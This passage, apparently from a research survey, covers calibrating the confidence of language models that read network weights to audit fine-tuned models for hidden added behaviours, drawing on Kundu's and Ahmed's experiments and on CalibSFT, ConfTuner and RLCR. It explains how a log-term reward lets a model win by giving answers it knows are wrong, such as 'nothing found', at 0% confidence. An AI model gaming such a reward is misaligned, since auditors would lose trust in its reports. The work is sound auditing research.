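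Another option is to ask for confidence in a separate call. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model saw the question again with its earlier answer and then rated that answer. The second call may work better if it doesn't say who wrote the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared prompts that presented an answer as the model's own with prompts that presented it as the user's, and found that models were overconfident when the answer was presented as their own. For a weight reader, the second call has to include the weights again, because without them the model can judge only whether the description sounds plausible.

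**One number or several.** A single confidence number for a whole record doesn't show which field is weak. In Ahmed's test with the satellite-image network, Claude gave 70% for the type of image and 45% for the classes. Both answers were wrong, but the separate numbers showed which one Claude was less sure of. For fields with a fixed list, the prompt can also ask for a probability for each option, which shows the auditor the reader's second choice as well as its first. Michael and colleagues did this, and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 100%.

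**The scale.** *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six language models and found that the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of responses on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20, after adjusting for differences in accuracy. Models preferred round numbers even on scales with unusual endpoints. The best scale may depend on training, because Wang and colleagues got their lowest calibration error from steps of one percentage point in models trained to use them.

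A reader can also express confidence by choosing a label with a stated range. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces a prompt with ten such labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). If software converts each label to the middle of its range, confidence never exceeds 95%, which keeps the log score finite. When token probabilities are available, software can instead use them to average over the numbers the reader might have written. This gives a wider spread of values, but in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) the extra variation wasn't enough to make a confidence-based training method work well.

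A prompt can give the reader the option of finding nothing. In Kundu's tests with untrained networks, Claude used an "untrained" option when the prompt offered one. Cha and colleagues offered no such option. When they removed the weights, GPT-6 Astra still chose a shape for 59 of the 60 networks and was right for ten, the number expected from random guessing.

The prompt should also say what a confidence in "nothing found" means. In one of Ahmed's runs, Claude listed every class of a barely trained network as unknown, with 1% confidence. That might mean Claude had almost no idea what the classes were, or that it was almost certain "unknown" was wrong. The prompt can remove this ambiguity by treating "nothing found" as a claim about the network, with its own probability of being true.

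**Hints about the right level.** Ahmed's prompts told Claude that if the weights didn't support an answer it should "say so and give a low confidence". This is reasonable advice, but it makes low numbers harder to interpret, because Claude may have been following the instruction instead of judging the evidence. Ahmed didn't test a version without this instruction. Running both versions on the same networks would show how much the average confidence moves and whether AUROC changes. Explaining how the numbers will be scored seems better, since that gives the reader a reason to be accurate without suggesting that it aim high or low.

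### An example prompt and record

The prompt below applies these choices to the customer-service chatbot. It follows the weights and the lists of allowed behaviours and triggers.

```text
The weights above are the change that fine-tuning made to one language model.
Some models in this test have an added behaviour and others have none.
```

Describe what you find in the weights and quote the evidence for it.
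Then complete the record, using only answers from the lists.

A reader can be asked to give its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 20, where each point is 5 percentage points. About 70% of the answers it rates 14 should be correct. Each number is scored by its squared error, so the best number for the reader to give is its actual estimate.

1. behaviour: give up to three possible answers, each with a confidence.
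   "Nothing found" means that fine-tuning added none of the behaviours
   on the list. The confidences must not add up to more than 20.
2. trigger: assume your first behaviour is correct. Give the likeliest
   trigger and your confidence in it.
3. rate: assume your first behaviour is correct. Give a range, in percent,
   that has an 80% chance of containing the share of triggered replies
   that show it.
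4. sends_data: how likely is it that the model sends user data elsewhere?
5. other_change: how likely is it that the model has another deliberate
   change that this record does not mention?

If your first behaviour is "nothing found", write null for trigger and rate.
Return the evidence and the record as JSON.
```

A completed record might look like this:

```json
{
  "evidence": "...",
  "behaviour": [
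    {"answer": "promotes products", "confidence": 16},
    {"answer": "nothing found", "confidence": 2}
  ],
  "trigger": {"answer": "question about travel", "confidence": 10},
  "rate": {"low": 20, "high": 60},
  "sends_data": 1,
  "other_change": 5
}
```

Software divides each confidence by 20 to get a probability. Here the reader gives 80% to "promotes products" and 10% to "nothing found", which leaves 10% for the other listed behaviours. If the evaluator uses the log score, the software should keep these values within limits such as 1% and 99%. Steps of five percentage points are too coarse for rare behaviour, where the difference between 1% and 4% matters, so the data question may need a scale from 0 to 100.

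The same record works for other methods because the behaviours come from a fixed list. An auditor can request it ten times at temperature 1 and count how often each behaviour comes first. If the reader's token probabilities are available, the auditor can score every behaviour on the list directly, which has given the best results on activation oracles.

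## What confidence has tracked when general models read weights

In some tests of reading weights, Claude Opus 5.5's stated confidence has been much more informative than that of the activation oracles, but in others it has been no better. Two studies from November 2026, by Kundu and by Ahmed, recorded Claude's confidence on small networks of known origin. Many of their results are consistent with Claude being confident when a network resembles something it remembers, such as a famous dataset or a standard benchmark. If that is right, its confidence is fairly reliable for familiar networks but misleading for those that only look familiar.

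### Atari games

Kundu trained one network on each of four Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway. The networks read the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout, so the first layer doesn't contain a picture of the board, unlike in the MIT experiment. All four also choose from the same 18 actions, so the layer sizes show that a network plays Atari but not which game.

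Claude received the 13,586 weights as text, without tools or a list of candidate games. The prompt described the inputs and actions, asked for the game and a confidence between 0 and 1, and allowed the answer "untrained / random weights". Kundu asked five times about each network. As controls, he added two untrained networks and a copy of each trained network with its hidden units reordered, and asked about each copy twice. Reordering doesn't change the network's behaviour, so it shouldn't change the answer. A game counted as read if Claude named it in at least three of the five attempts on its network and in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other networks.

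| Game | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 84% |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 65% |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 56% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 17% |

By this rule, Claude read three of the four games. Its confidence averaged 71% on right answers and 23% on wrong ones, though Kundu doesn't say whether these averages include the controls. Across the four games, its confidence averaged 56% while 70% of its main answers were right, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence was still useful, since answering every question about a game with that game's average confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of 70%.

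But most of that advantage comes from one network. Claude never recognised Ms. Pac-Man and never gave an answer about it more than 30% confidence. With only one network per game, the test mainly shows that Claude could tell one hard network from three easier ones. It gives little evidence on whether confidence separates right from wrong answers about the same network, because only Breakout had both. If the 23% covers just the main attempts, the one wrong answer about Breakout must have had a confidence of roughly 50%, close to that game's average.

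Claude's explanations help show where the numbers came from. It looked for the memory bytes with unusually large weights and for the actions that the output layer favoured. Freeway was easy to identify from the actions, because the player mostly moves up and every "up" action had a positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, Claude matched the important bytes to memory maps published by hobbyists and researchers, one of which puts the horizontal position of Breakout's ball in byte 99. Kundu checked these claims and found that both the bytes and their meanings were correct.

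On Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the bytes with large weights, but it couldn't recall a map that fitted them. It guessed Breakout three times in seven, counting the reordered copies, and said the evidence was weak. So on this test, Claude's low confidence reflected its failure to recognise the pattern, which was a good reason for doubt.

### Control tasks with a misleading shape

The same model was badly overconfident when the shape of the network suggested the wrong answer. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). These tasks normally have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would reveal the task, so Kundu padded the networks until all four had eight inputs and four actions. The spare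 inputs were filled with zeros, and the spare actions were mapped to real ones. Kundu told the model only that the network came from a widely used benchmark, without mentioning the padding.

The networks had eight inputs and four actions, which is LunarLander's normal shape. Kundu calls this a design error. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on the trained networks, including the reordered copies. Its confidence averaged about 82% when it was wrong and was no higher when it was right.

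Kundu then padded the networks to ten inputs and five actions, a shape that none of the four tasks uses. That shape matches one player in *simple_adversary*, a less famous multi-agent game, and Claude answered *simple_adversary* in 21 of 28 attempts. Its confidence was much lower this time, averaging 35% on wrong answers and 67% on right ones. The accuracies below cover the 20 main attempts in each test. Kundu doesn't say exactly which attempts the confidence averages cover.

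| Test | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 70% | 71% | 23% | 56% |
| Control, LunarLander's shape | 35% | No higher than when wrong | About 82% | Probably near 80% |
| Control, second shape | 30% | 67% | 35% | 44% |

Claude was about 14 points underconfident on Atari, 14 points overconfident on the second control test and perhaps 45 points overconfident on the first. A correction based on the Atari results would have raised Claude's confidence on the control tasks, making it even more overconfident there.

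In the first control test, Claude had evidence against its answer and explained it away. The padded CartPole network has only two real actions, so its four outputs come in nearly identical pairs. Claude noticed the pairs in every CartPole attempt but took them for the spacecraft's two side engines.

In the second test, all seven right answers mentioned padding or unused inputs, and none of the 21 wrong ones did. In one right answer, Claude reasoned that an input that is always zero never receives a training signal, so its weights should still have their starting pattern. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and named Acrobot, which has six inputs. The right answers used 5,600 to 28,800 output tokens, while a typical wrong one used about 2,000. The 67% therefore seems to reflect actual analysis of the weights, but it is based on only six or seven answers, four of them about the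 same Acrobot network.

### Image classifiers

Ahmed tested Claude on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The prompt included every weight to three decimal places, the formula for each layer and the input format (a 32-by-32 colour image), but no class names. Claude had no tools, and each question went to a new session. Ahmed ran nearly every condition once, on networks trained from a single random seed. He wrote scoring rules before most of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code applied them without a second grader.

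The original question was "Which dataset was it trained on?" The table gives all 11 answers.

| Target network | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two networks | CIFAR-10 | 90%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 with outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 with weights scrambled | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| KMNIST, two networks | MNIST | 80%, 85% |
| Fast food, three networks | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50%, 60% |
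| Cats and dogs, first network | CIFAKE | 30% |
| Cats and dogs, second network | Cats vs Dogs | 35% |

In CIFAR-10's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude found this split in the signs of the final layer's weights, so it had real evidence for the name. To test whether Claude could also tell what each output meant, Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes the numbering but not the network's accuracy.

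Claude found the split in its new position but then said that the groups matched the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, reading automobile and truck, for example, as deer and horse. It listed an odd relation between its supposed "cat" and "dog" as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it never considered that someone might have changed the order. The 72% is hard to grade because Claude named the right dataset but claimed that the standard order fitted. Ahmed marked the answer as a failure because of that claim.

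The scrambled network kept the same numbers in each of its 22 arrays but in random positions, and its accuracy fell to 7.78%. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and said its guess relied partly on CIFAR-10 being so common. But it didn't notice the scrambling, and still argued that the weights suggested natural colour photographs.

Claude's confidence moved in the right direction, falling by half to 45%, but that is still high for a network with no usable structure. It is also about as confident as Claude was in "CIFAR-10" on the fast-food networks, where that answer was wrong. Perhaps Claude gives "CIFAR-10" 45% to 60% for any small classifier of this shape when nothing rules it out.

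Claude identified KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was right that the images were greyscale, with light strokes on a dark background. The way Ahmed prepared the images may have contributed to the mistake. Claude estimated the background value at about −0.41 and compared it with the standard values of −0.42 for MNIST and −0.55 for KMNIST. The true value was −0.47, which is closer to MNIST's, because Ahmed had added a border to each image before normalising. Whether 80% to 85% confidence was too high also depends on the claim being judged, since "handwritten characters" would have been true even though "MNIST" was false.

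Excluding the scrambled network, whose right answer is debatable, four of Claude's other ten answers were right. Its average confidence was 64%, and its AUROC was 0.71. But all of that discrimination comes from the three CIFAR-10 networks. Among the other seven, the only right answer had a confidence of 35%, and five of the six wrong answers had higher confidence.

### Separate confidence for image type and classes

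Ahmed's revised prompt asks for these two confidences, makes the dataset name optional, and drops some wording that could steer Claude towards famous datasets. The satellite images come from the SAT-6 dataset. Ahmed used one network fully trained on SAT-6 and two that he stopped training after about three updates.

| Target network | Image type | Confidence | Classes in the right position | Confidence |
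|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual layer sizes | Right | 95% | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, unusual layer sizes | Right | 92% | 10 of 10 | 85% |
| KMNIST | Partly right: called digits | 85% | 0 of 10 | 65% |
| SAT-6, fully trained | Wrong: animal photos | 70% | 0 of 6 | 45% |
| SAT-6, barely trained | Partly right: outdoor scenes | 30% | 0 of 6 | 3% |
| SAT-6, barely trained, second network | No answer | 10% | All "unknown" | 1% |

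Claude was always less confident in the classes than in the image type, which makes sense because the classes are harder to work out. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, where Claude relied most on memory. In the session with the usual layer sizes, Claude said that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which". It used the standard order to tell cat from dog, and still gave its ten labels 90%. Assuming the standard order was reasonable for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but on the network with reordered outputs it led Claude to get every pair wrong.

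The prompt also doesn't define "confidence in classes". A reader could take 45% as the expected share of correct labels or as the probability that the whole list is correct. The ambiguity makes little difference for the fully trained satellite network, because none of the labels was correct.

That network was almost perfectly accurate, so its weights did contain the information. Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, which is trees, but it labelled the output "frog". It also found a real link between outputs 1 and 3, which are buildings and roads, but labelled them "cat" and "dog". It labelled output 0 "bird". These four labels match the animals' positions in a list of CIFAR-10's six animals in their standard order.

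Quoting the weights accurately didn't mean an answer was right either. Ahmed checked 30 items Claude had quoted about one of the fast-food networks, and all 30 were correct, but Claude's answer, CIFAR-10 with 60% confidence, was wrong. Spot-checking the cited numbers would have given an auditor unwarranted confidence in that answer.

### Does confidence follow a familiar template?

Ahmed argues that Claude does accurate arithmetic on parts of the weights, then interprets the results by matching them to datasets it knows. Kundu likewise concludes that Claude relies on its prior expectations when asked about training data. Neither study tried to explain the confidence numbers, but the same idea extends to them. Confidence would then measure how well the network matches a combination of shape, weight patterns and labels that Claude remembers.

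Alternatively, Claude's confidence may reflect how strong its evidence is. The two explanations usually predict the same thing. For instance, the memory maps Claude remembered for Pong and Breakout were correct, so a good fit was also good evidence. To tell the explanations apart, we need networks that fit a familiar but wrong template. The four clear cases are the control networks with LunarLander's shape, the reordered CIFAR-10 network, KMNIST and the fully trained satellite network. Claude's confidence was between 70% and 85% in all of them.

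Neither study contains the opposite case, a correct and confident reading of something unfamiliar. The closest example comes from Goworek and colleagues, who trained networks on games they had designed themselves. In one game, the player stays on the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one of three attempts, GPT-6 Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, and described a shooting gallery. It gave this inference 64% confidence. In the other two attempts, it compared the game to Asterix, an old Atari title.

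Some results count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a network's outer shape alone determines Claude's answers and confidence. Claude recognised all eight untrained networks in Kundu's Atari and control tests, with confidence between 80% and 90%, although they had the same shapes as the trained ones. It gave low confidence to its wrong Atari answers, even though Breakout is a very familiar game. Given identical wording and networks of the same shape, it described KMNIST as grey strokes and CIFAR-10 as colour photographs, so the weights themselves changed its answer.

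A broader version can account for these results. PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, sets the scale of starting weights by a known formula. Claude identified untrained networks partly by that scale, which could count as a template too. The scrambled CIFAR-10 network, which matches no standard starting pattern, went unnoticed. However, Kundu's prompt offered "untrained" as an answer and Ahmed's did not. The low confidence on Ms. Pac-Man also makes sense if the relevant template is a memory map and none fitted.

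A flexible enough idea of a template can explain any result. In the second control test, for example, the network's shape matched *simple_adversary* exactly, yet Claude's average confidence in wrong answers was only 35%, less than half of what it was with LunarLander's shape. This could be because *simple_adversary* is less well known than LunarLander, or because Claude gave more weight to the evidence against its answer. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

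The broader version seems to describe these results best. If it is right, Claude will be most overconfident on unfamiliar networks that resemble famous ones. Testing this would require specifying in advance which templates each network fits and how well.

### Why mostly single runs can't settle it

The most suggestive pattern in Ahmed's study is the fall from 90% to 72% to 45% as he changed the CIFAR-10 network, but it comes from only one run of each version. If the changes had no effect, three different numbers varying at random would still fall in that order one time in six.

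Similar networks got fairly similar numbers. The two CIFAR-10 networks differed by two points, the two KMNIST networks by five and the three fast-food networks by at most 15. This suggests the drop to 45% is more than noise, but the drop to 72% is only 18 points and could plausibly be chance.

Cha and colleagues show for the general case that one answer to each altered input isn't enough to test reliably whether the alteration changed a reader's range of answers, however often researchers repeat the question about the original. With three runs of the original network and three of the scrambled one, there are 20 ways to divide the six confidence numbers into two groups of three, so the three highest would all belong to the original by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each, the five highest would all belong to the original by chance one time in 252. Repeats needn't be expensive, since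 Kundu's 30 Atari calls cost $5.93 in total.

More runs would solve only part of the problem, because repeated questions about one network show only how Claude responds to that network. Kundu asked about each main network five times but had only one network per task. He also used copies with the hidden units reordered, but these added less than he had hoped. Claude reads the weights row by row, and reordering the hidden units leaves the same set of numbers in each input's row, so he describes the control as close to trivial. He suggests either reordering the input bytes and telling the model that reads the weights, or training new networks from different seeds.

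Familiarity was also confounded with other differences between the networks. The fast-food networks were less familiar than the CIFAR-10 networks but also much less accurate, with test scores between 53% and 58%. The satellite comparison kept the dataset and architecture the same, but the low-accuracy network had barely trained, so it lacked structure that any reader would need. Ahmed also tested the reordered and scrambled networks only with the original question, which encourages answers that name a well-known dataset.

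A better experiment would vary familiarity and evidence separately. Researchers could train many networks on famous and newly made datasets, give half of each group a misleading shape or label order, and check with a trained classifier that the weights still reveal the answer. If confidence follows evidence, it should be similar for famous and new datasets when the weights are equally informative, but if it follows templates, it should be higher for the famous ones and stay high when the shape is misleading.

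### Why Claude's numbers sometimes worked when the oracles' didn't

Claude's written confidence was informative on Atari and in the second control test, unlike the numbers the activation oracles wrote. The difference has at least three possible explanations, and no study separates them.

**Model capability.** Claude Opus 5.5 is much more capable than the oracles, which use models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. A more capable model may be better at noticing that its evidence is weak. But capability alone can't be enough, because the same model was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones in the first control test, and its confidence was equally uninformative in Kundu's test with diffusion models.

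**Reasoning before the answer.** Claude wrote out its reasoning before giving a confidence number, while the oracles gave a short answer and then a number in a second reply. Reasoning lets a model notice that a memory map doesn't fit and lower its confidence. The long responses that led to right answers in the second control test support this. On Atari, however, Claude wrote the most about Ms. Pac-Man, which it never got right. And the session that mistook satellite images for animal photos, with 70% confidence, reasoned until it reached its output limit of 128,000 tokens. Long reasoning may help when it turns up the decisive clue, but it can also produce a more elaborate case for the wrong answer.

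An oracle receives ten vectors that it can't quote or inspect one number at a time. Claude had the weights as text, so it could compare rows and check a specific idea against them. The answers also differ, because Atari games have published memory maps that either fit or don't, and nothing comparable exists for one of 20 secret words.

The instructions might matter too. Kundu used a system prompt to ask Claude to answer "carefully and honestly". The oracles' prompt had no such instruction, and no advice about low confidence like Ahmed's.

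The effect of reasoning would probably be the easiest to test. Kundu notes that reasoning can't be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5 and that he used only one effort setting, so the test would need a different model or a comparison between settings. Researchers could give the same networks to an open model with and without reasoning, keeping the prompt and answer format the same. They could also let an activation oracle reason about its answer before it gives a confidence number. If its confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones, the oracles' failure would have more to do with how researchers asked than with what the models could assess.

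## Training and recalibrating a reader's confidence

A better prompt can only draw out information that a reader's outputs already contain. To improve the confidence further, researchers have to train the reader, or adjust its numbers afterwards, using claims they have already checked. Checked claims are hard to get in most fields, but here researchers can build the target networks themselves, so they know the right description in advance. Apparently no one has yet used such networks to train a reader to give graded probabilities. The available methods come from work on models that answer ordinary questions.

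### Building and splitting the networks

To make networks for their Imprint Reader, Chen and colleagues had a language model draw up 10,000 behaviours in seven categories, including reasoning habits, decision preferences and personas. For each behaviour that passed their checks, they generated eight example conversations in which the user never asks for it, then fine-tuned an adapter on them for 64 steps. They tested the results and dropped 495 behaviours that hadn't taken hold, along with 451 facts from a parallel set. Without that test, a reader that correctly found nothing would be marked wrong.

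A pipeline that also trains confidence could look like this:

1. Build several thousand adapters, including some with no added behaviour, and run each fine-tuned model to confirm what it does.
2. Sort the adapters into behaviour families, so that "promotes hotels" and "promotes insurance" fall together, and divide whole families into three groups.
3. Train the reader to write descriptions of the first group.
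4. Have the finished reader describe each network in the second group several times, and grade every claim by rules fixed in advance.
5. Train or adjust the confidence on those graded claims.
6. Test on the third group, and compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast taken from the second.

Step 2 matters because a random split puts near-copies of the same behaviour in both the fitting and the test data. Torrielli and colleagues measured this effect on activation oracles. They adjusted each method's confidence with isotonic regression, which replaces a stated confidence with the accuracy observed around that level. They fitted the adjustment first on a random half of the answers, then separately on answers for ten of the 20 secret words, testing the second version on the other ten words. The table gives the ECE after each adjustment.

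| Oracle | Written number, random split | Written number, split by word | Candidate scoring, random split | Candidate scoring, split by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.007 | 0.217 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.013 | 0.139 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

After adjustment, even the useless written numbers look almost perfectly calibrated on the random split, because both halves contain the same 20 words. The split by word gives a different result. The Qwen3-8B oracle wrote nearly 100 every time, and its ECE before the adjustment implies that it was right about 52% of the time on the ten words used for fitting but only about 30% on the ten test words. The adjustment therefore turned "100" into roughly 52%, which was 22 points too high for the test words. Torrielli and colleagues divided the words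 only once, so the differences between oracles are partly luck. Still, the 20 words were versions of a single task, and whole behaviour families probably differ more.

### Why confidence labels need unseen networks

The second group is needed because a reader does better on networks it trained on than on new ones. The Imprint Reader processed nearly every training update eight times, each time with the right description as its target, so it could learn to recognise an update without learning to interpret it. Suppose a reader is right about 90% of the networks it trained on and 40% of new ones. If the graded claims come from the training networks, even a proper scoring rule gives the best score to 90% confidence, and the reader will then state 90% about new networks too.

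If networks are scarce, researchers can divide them into five parts and train five readers, each on four of the parts. Each reader then describes the part it wasn't trained on. This gives fair labels for every network but requires five training runs. A final reader trained on all the networks will probably be a little more accurate than those five, so its confidence may be slightly too low.

Holding out whole families can also make confidence too low if the auditor will mostly meet families the reader was trained on. The split should therefore resemble the audits the reader is meant for. Holding out whole families seems to match audits for unanticipated hidden behaviour most closely.

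### Supervised confidence targets

The most direct training method is to write down the confidence the reader should have given and fine-tune it to produce that number. The difficulty is choosing the number, since one graded claim gives only a 1 or a 0. Wang and colleagues use a method called CalibSFT, which samples 50 answers to each question. If q is the share of the 50 that are right, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target for each answer is

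c = λq + (1 − λ)z, with λ = 0.5.

Suppose a reader describes one network 50 times and is right ten times, so its success rate q is 0.2. The ten right descriptions get a target of 60% and the 40 wrong ones get 10%. These targets average 20%, so if the reader gave every description of this network the same confidence, 20% would still score best under a proper scoring rule. Using q alone as the target would give every description 20%, which wouldn't train the reader to tell its right descriptions from its wrong ones.

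CalibSFT trains the model's confidence on all its answers but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. CalibSFT also samples every target value equally often, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Weight readers would need this balancing more, since they fail completely on many networks. But balancing makes success look more common than it is, which could raise a weak reader's confidence. Wang and colleagues found that it had little effect on calibration in their tests, where the model was right more than half the time on mathematics.

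The method cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.142. On general questions, which weren't in the training data, the ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. On those questions, the model's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A Brier loss on the confidence tokens

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to constructed confidence targets in general. They argue that averaging over similar questions assumes the questions are equally hard, that repeated sampling adds computation and noise, and that a judge model adds its own bias. Their method needs only a right-or-wrong grade for each answer.

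When the model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for each of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of writing i, and z is the grade, the loss is

Σ qᵢ(z − i/100)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times. Suppose a description is wrong and the model gives 90% probability to "100" and 10% to "50". The loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925, and training lowers it by moving probability towards smaller numbers.

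If answers of this kind are right with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ(i/100 − p)². This loss is smallest when all the probability is on the value of i/100 closest to p, so the loss is proper in the same sense as the Brier score.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets.

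| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other four sets, before | Other four sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

All values are ECE. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on, so training doesn't necessarily reach the best possible answer that the guarantee describes.

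### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers, gives each one a numerical reward and makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a guess costs nothing and the stated confidence doesn't matter. Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty, in a method called RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is the grade and c the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a right answer at 30% earns 0.51, and a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81.

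The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions kept both relevant paragraphs, a third had one removed and a third had both removed. The model therefore had to recognise how much evidence it had, which is close to what a weight reader needs to do. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with training a second model to estimate whether the first model's answers are right. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

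| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, but an average gap of 21 points remained on other datasets. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its doubts that the model wrote before stating its confidence. RLCR's ECE was still only 0.09 without the analysis, and asking the correctness-trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

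An easy test can make a model look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, one of the other sets, all the methods got about 90% of the questions right, so the correctness-trained model, which states 85% to 100% confidence on everything, looked well calibrated. A test of weight readers therefore needs to include many networks that the reader gets wrong.

### Why a log term can reward deliberate mistakes

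Both parts of the RLCR reward depend on the answer, so under some scoring rules but not others, the model could gain by choosing an answer it is sure is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports c = p. It earns p on average for correctness and loses p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of an honest report. The total is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right always has the best expected reward. (Vaguer answers are also likelier to be right, so the fixed fields of the record are still necessary.)

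With a log term, the reward is 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reader's stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the reader reports c = p, its average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier term | Expected reward, log term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
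| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log term, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Most descriptions by current weight readers have a chance well below that. Allowing the answer "nothing found" would make this easy to exploit, because a reader could give that answer with 0% confidence, without penalty, on a network that obviously has some added behaviour.

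Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, and the prompt allowed it to answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was unsure. When trained with the log term, it answered −1 almost every time, giving 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier term, its accuracy was 34.4%. The log term doesn't always cause this failure, however. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't suggest such an answer, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07.

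If confidence is capped, a large enough reward for correctness keeps the log term from making an answer that is less likely to be right score better on average. With limits of 1% and 99%, that reward must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6 points.

The Brier version has its own weakness, because it barely rewards the rare successes of a reader that is usually wrong. A reader that has a 2% chance of being right and reports that as its confidence earns only 1 − 0.98² = 0.04 for a correct description, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward. If a right answer is worth 2 points instead of 1, the same success earns 1.04. The best confidence to report is still p, the reader's chance of being right, and the expected reward becomes p² + p. Damani and colleagues weighted correctness and the Brier penalty equally, which suited a model that was right about 60% of the time.

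If the correctness part of the reward is removed, the model learns to give empty answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues avoided this by applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. This is the least disruptive option for a weight reader whose descriptions are unlikely to improve, though the resulting confidence scores may do little to separate good descriptions from bad ones.

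### Criticism and successors in 2026

Wang and colleagues argue that RLCR struggles to move a model away from the confidence values it tended to write before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes, and Qwen3-8B rarely writes a low one. They prove that the adjustment to each confidence value is proportional to its current probability, so training barely affects a value that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. In their RLCR run, the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few numbers that it wrote often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

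ConfTuner's loss covers all 101 numbers at once, but its adjustments are still proportional to the probabilities the model already assigns to them. This may partly explain why it worked so poorly on Qwen2.5-7B.

Their remedy is to run CalibSFT first, so that reinforcement learning starts from a model that already uses the whole scale.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | General questions, ECE | General questions, AUROC |
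|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Starting from CalibSFT also lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods, on both kinds of question.

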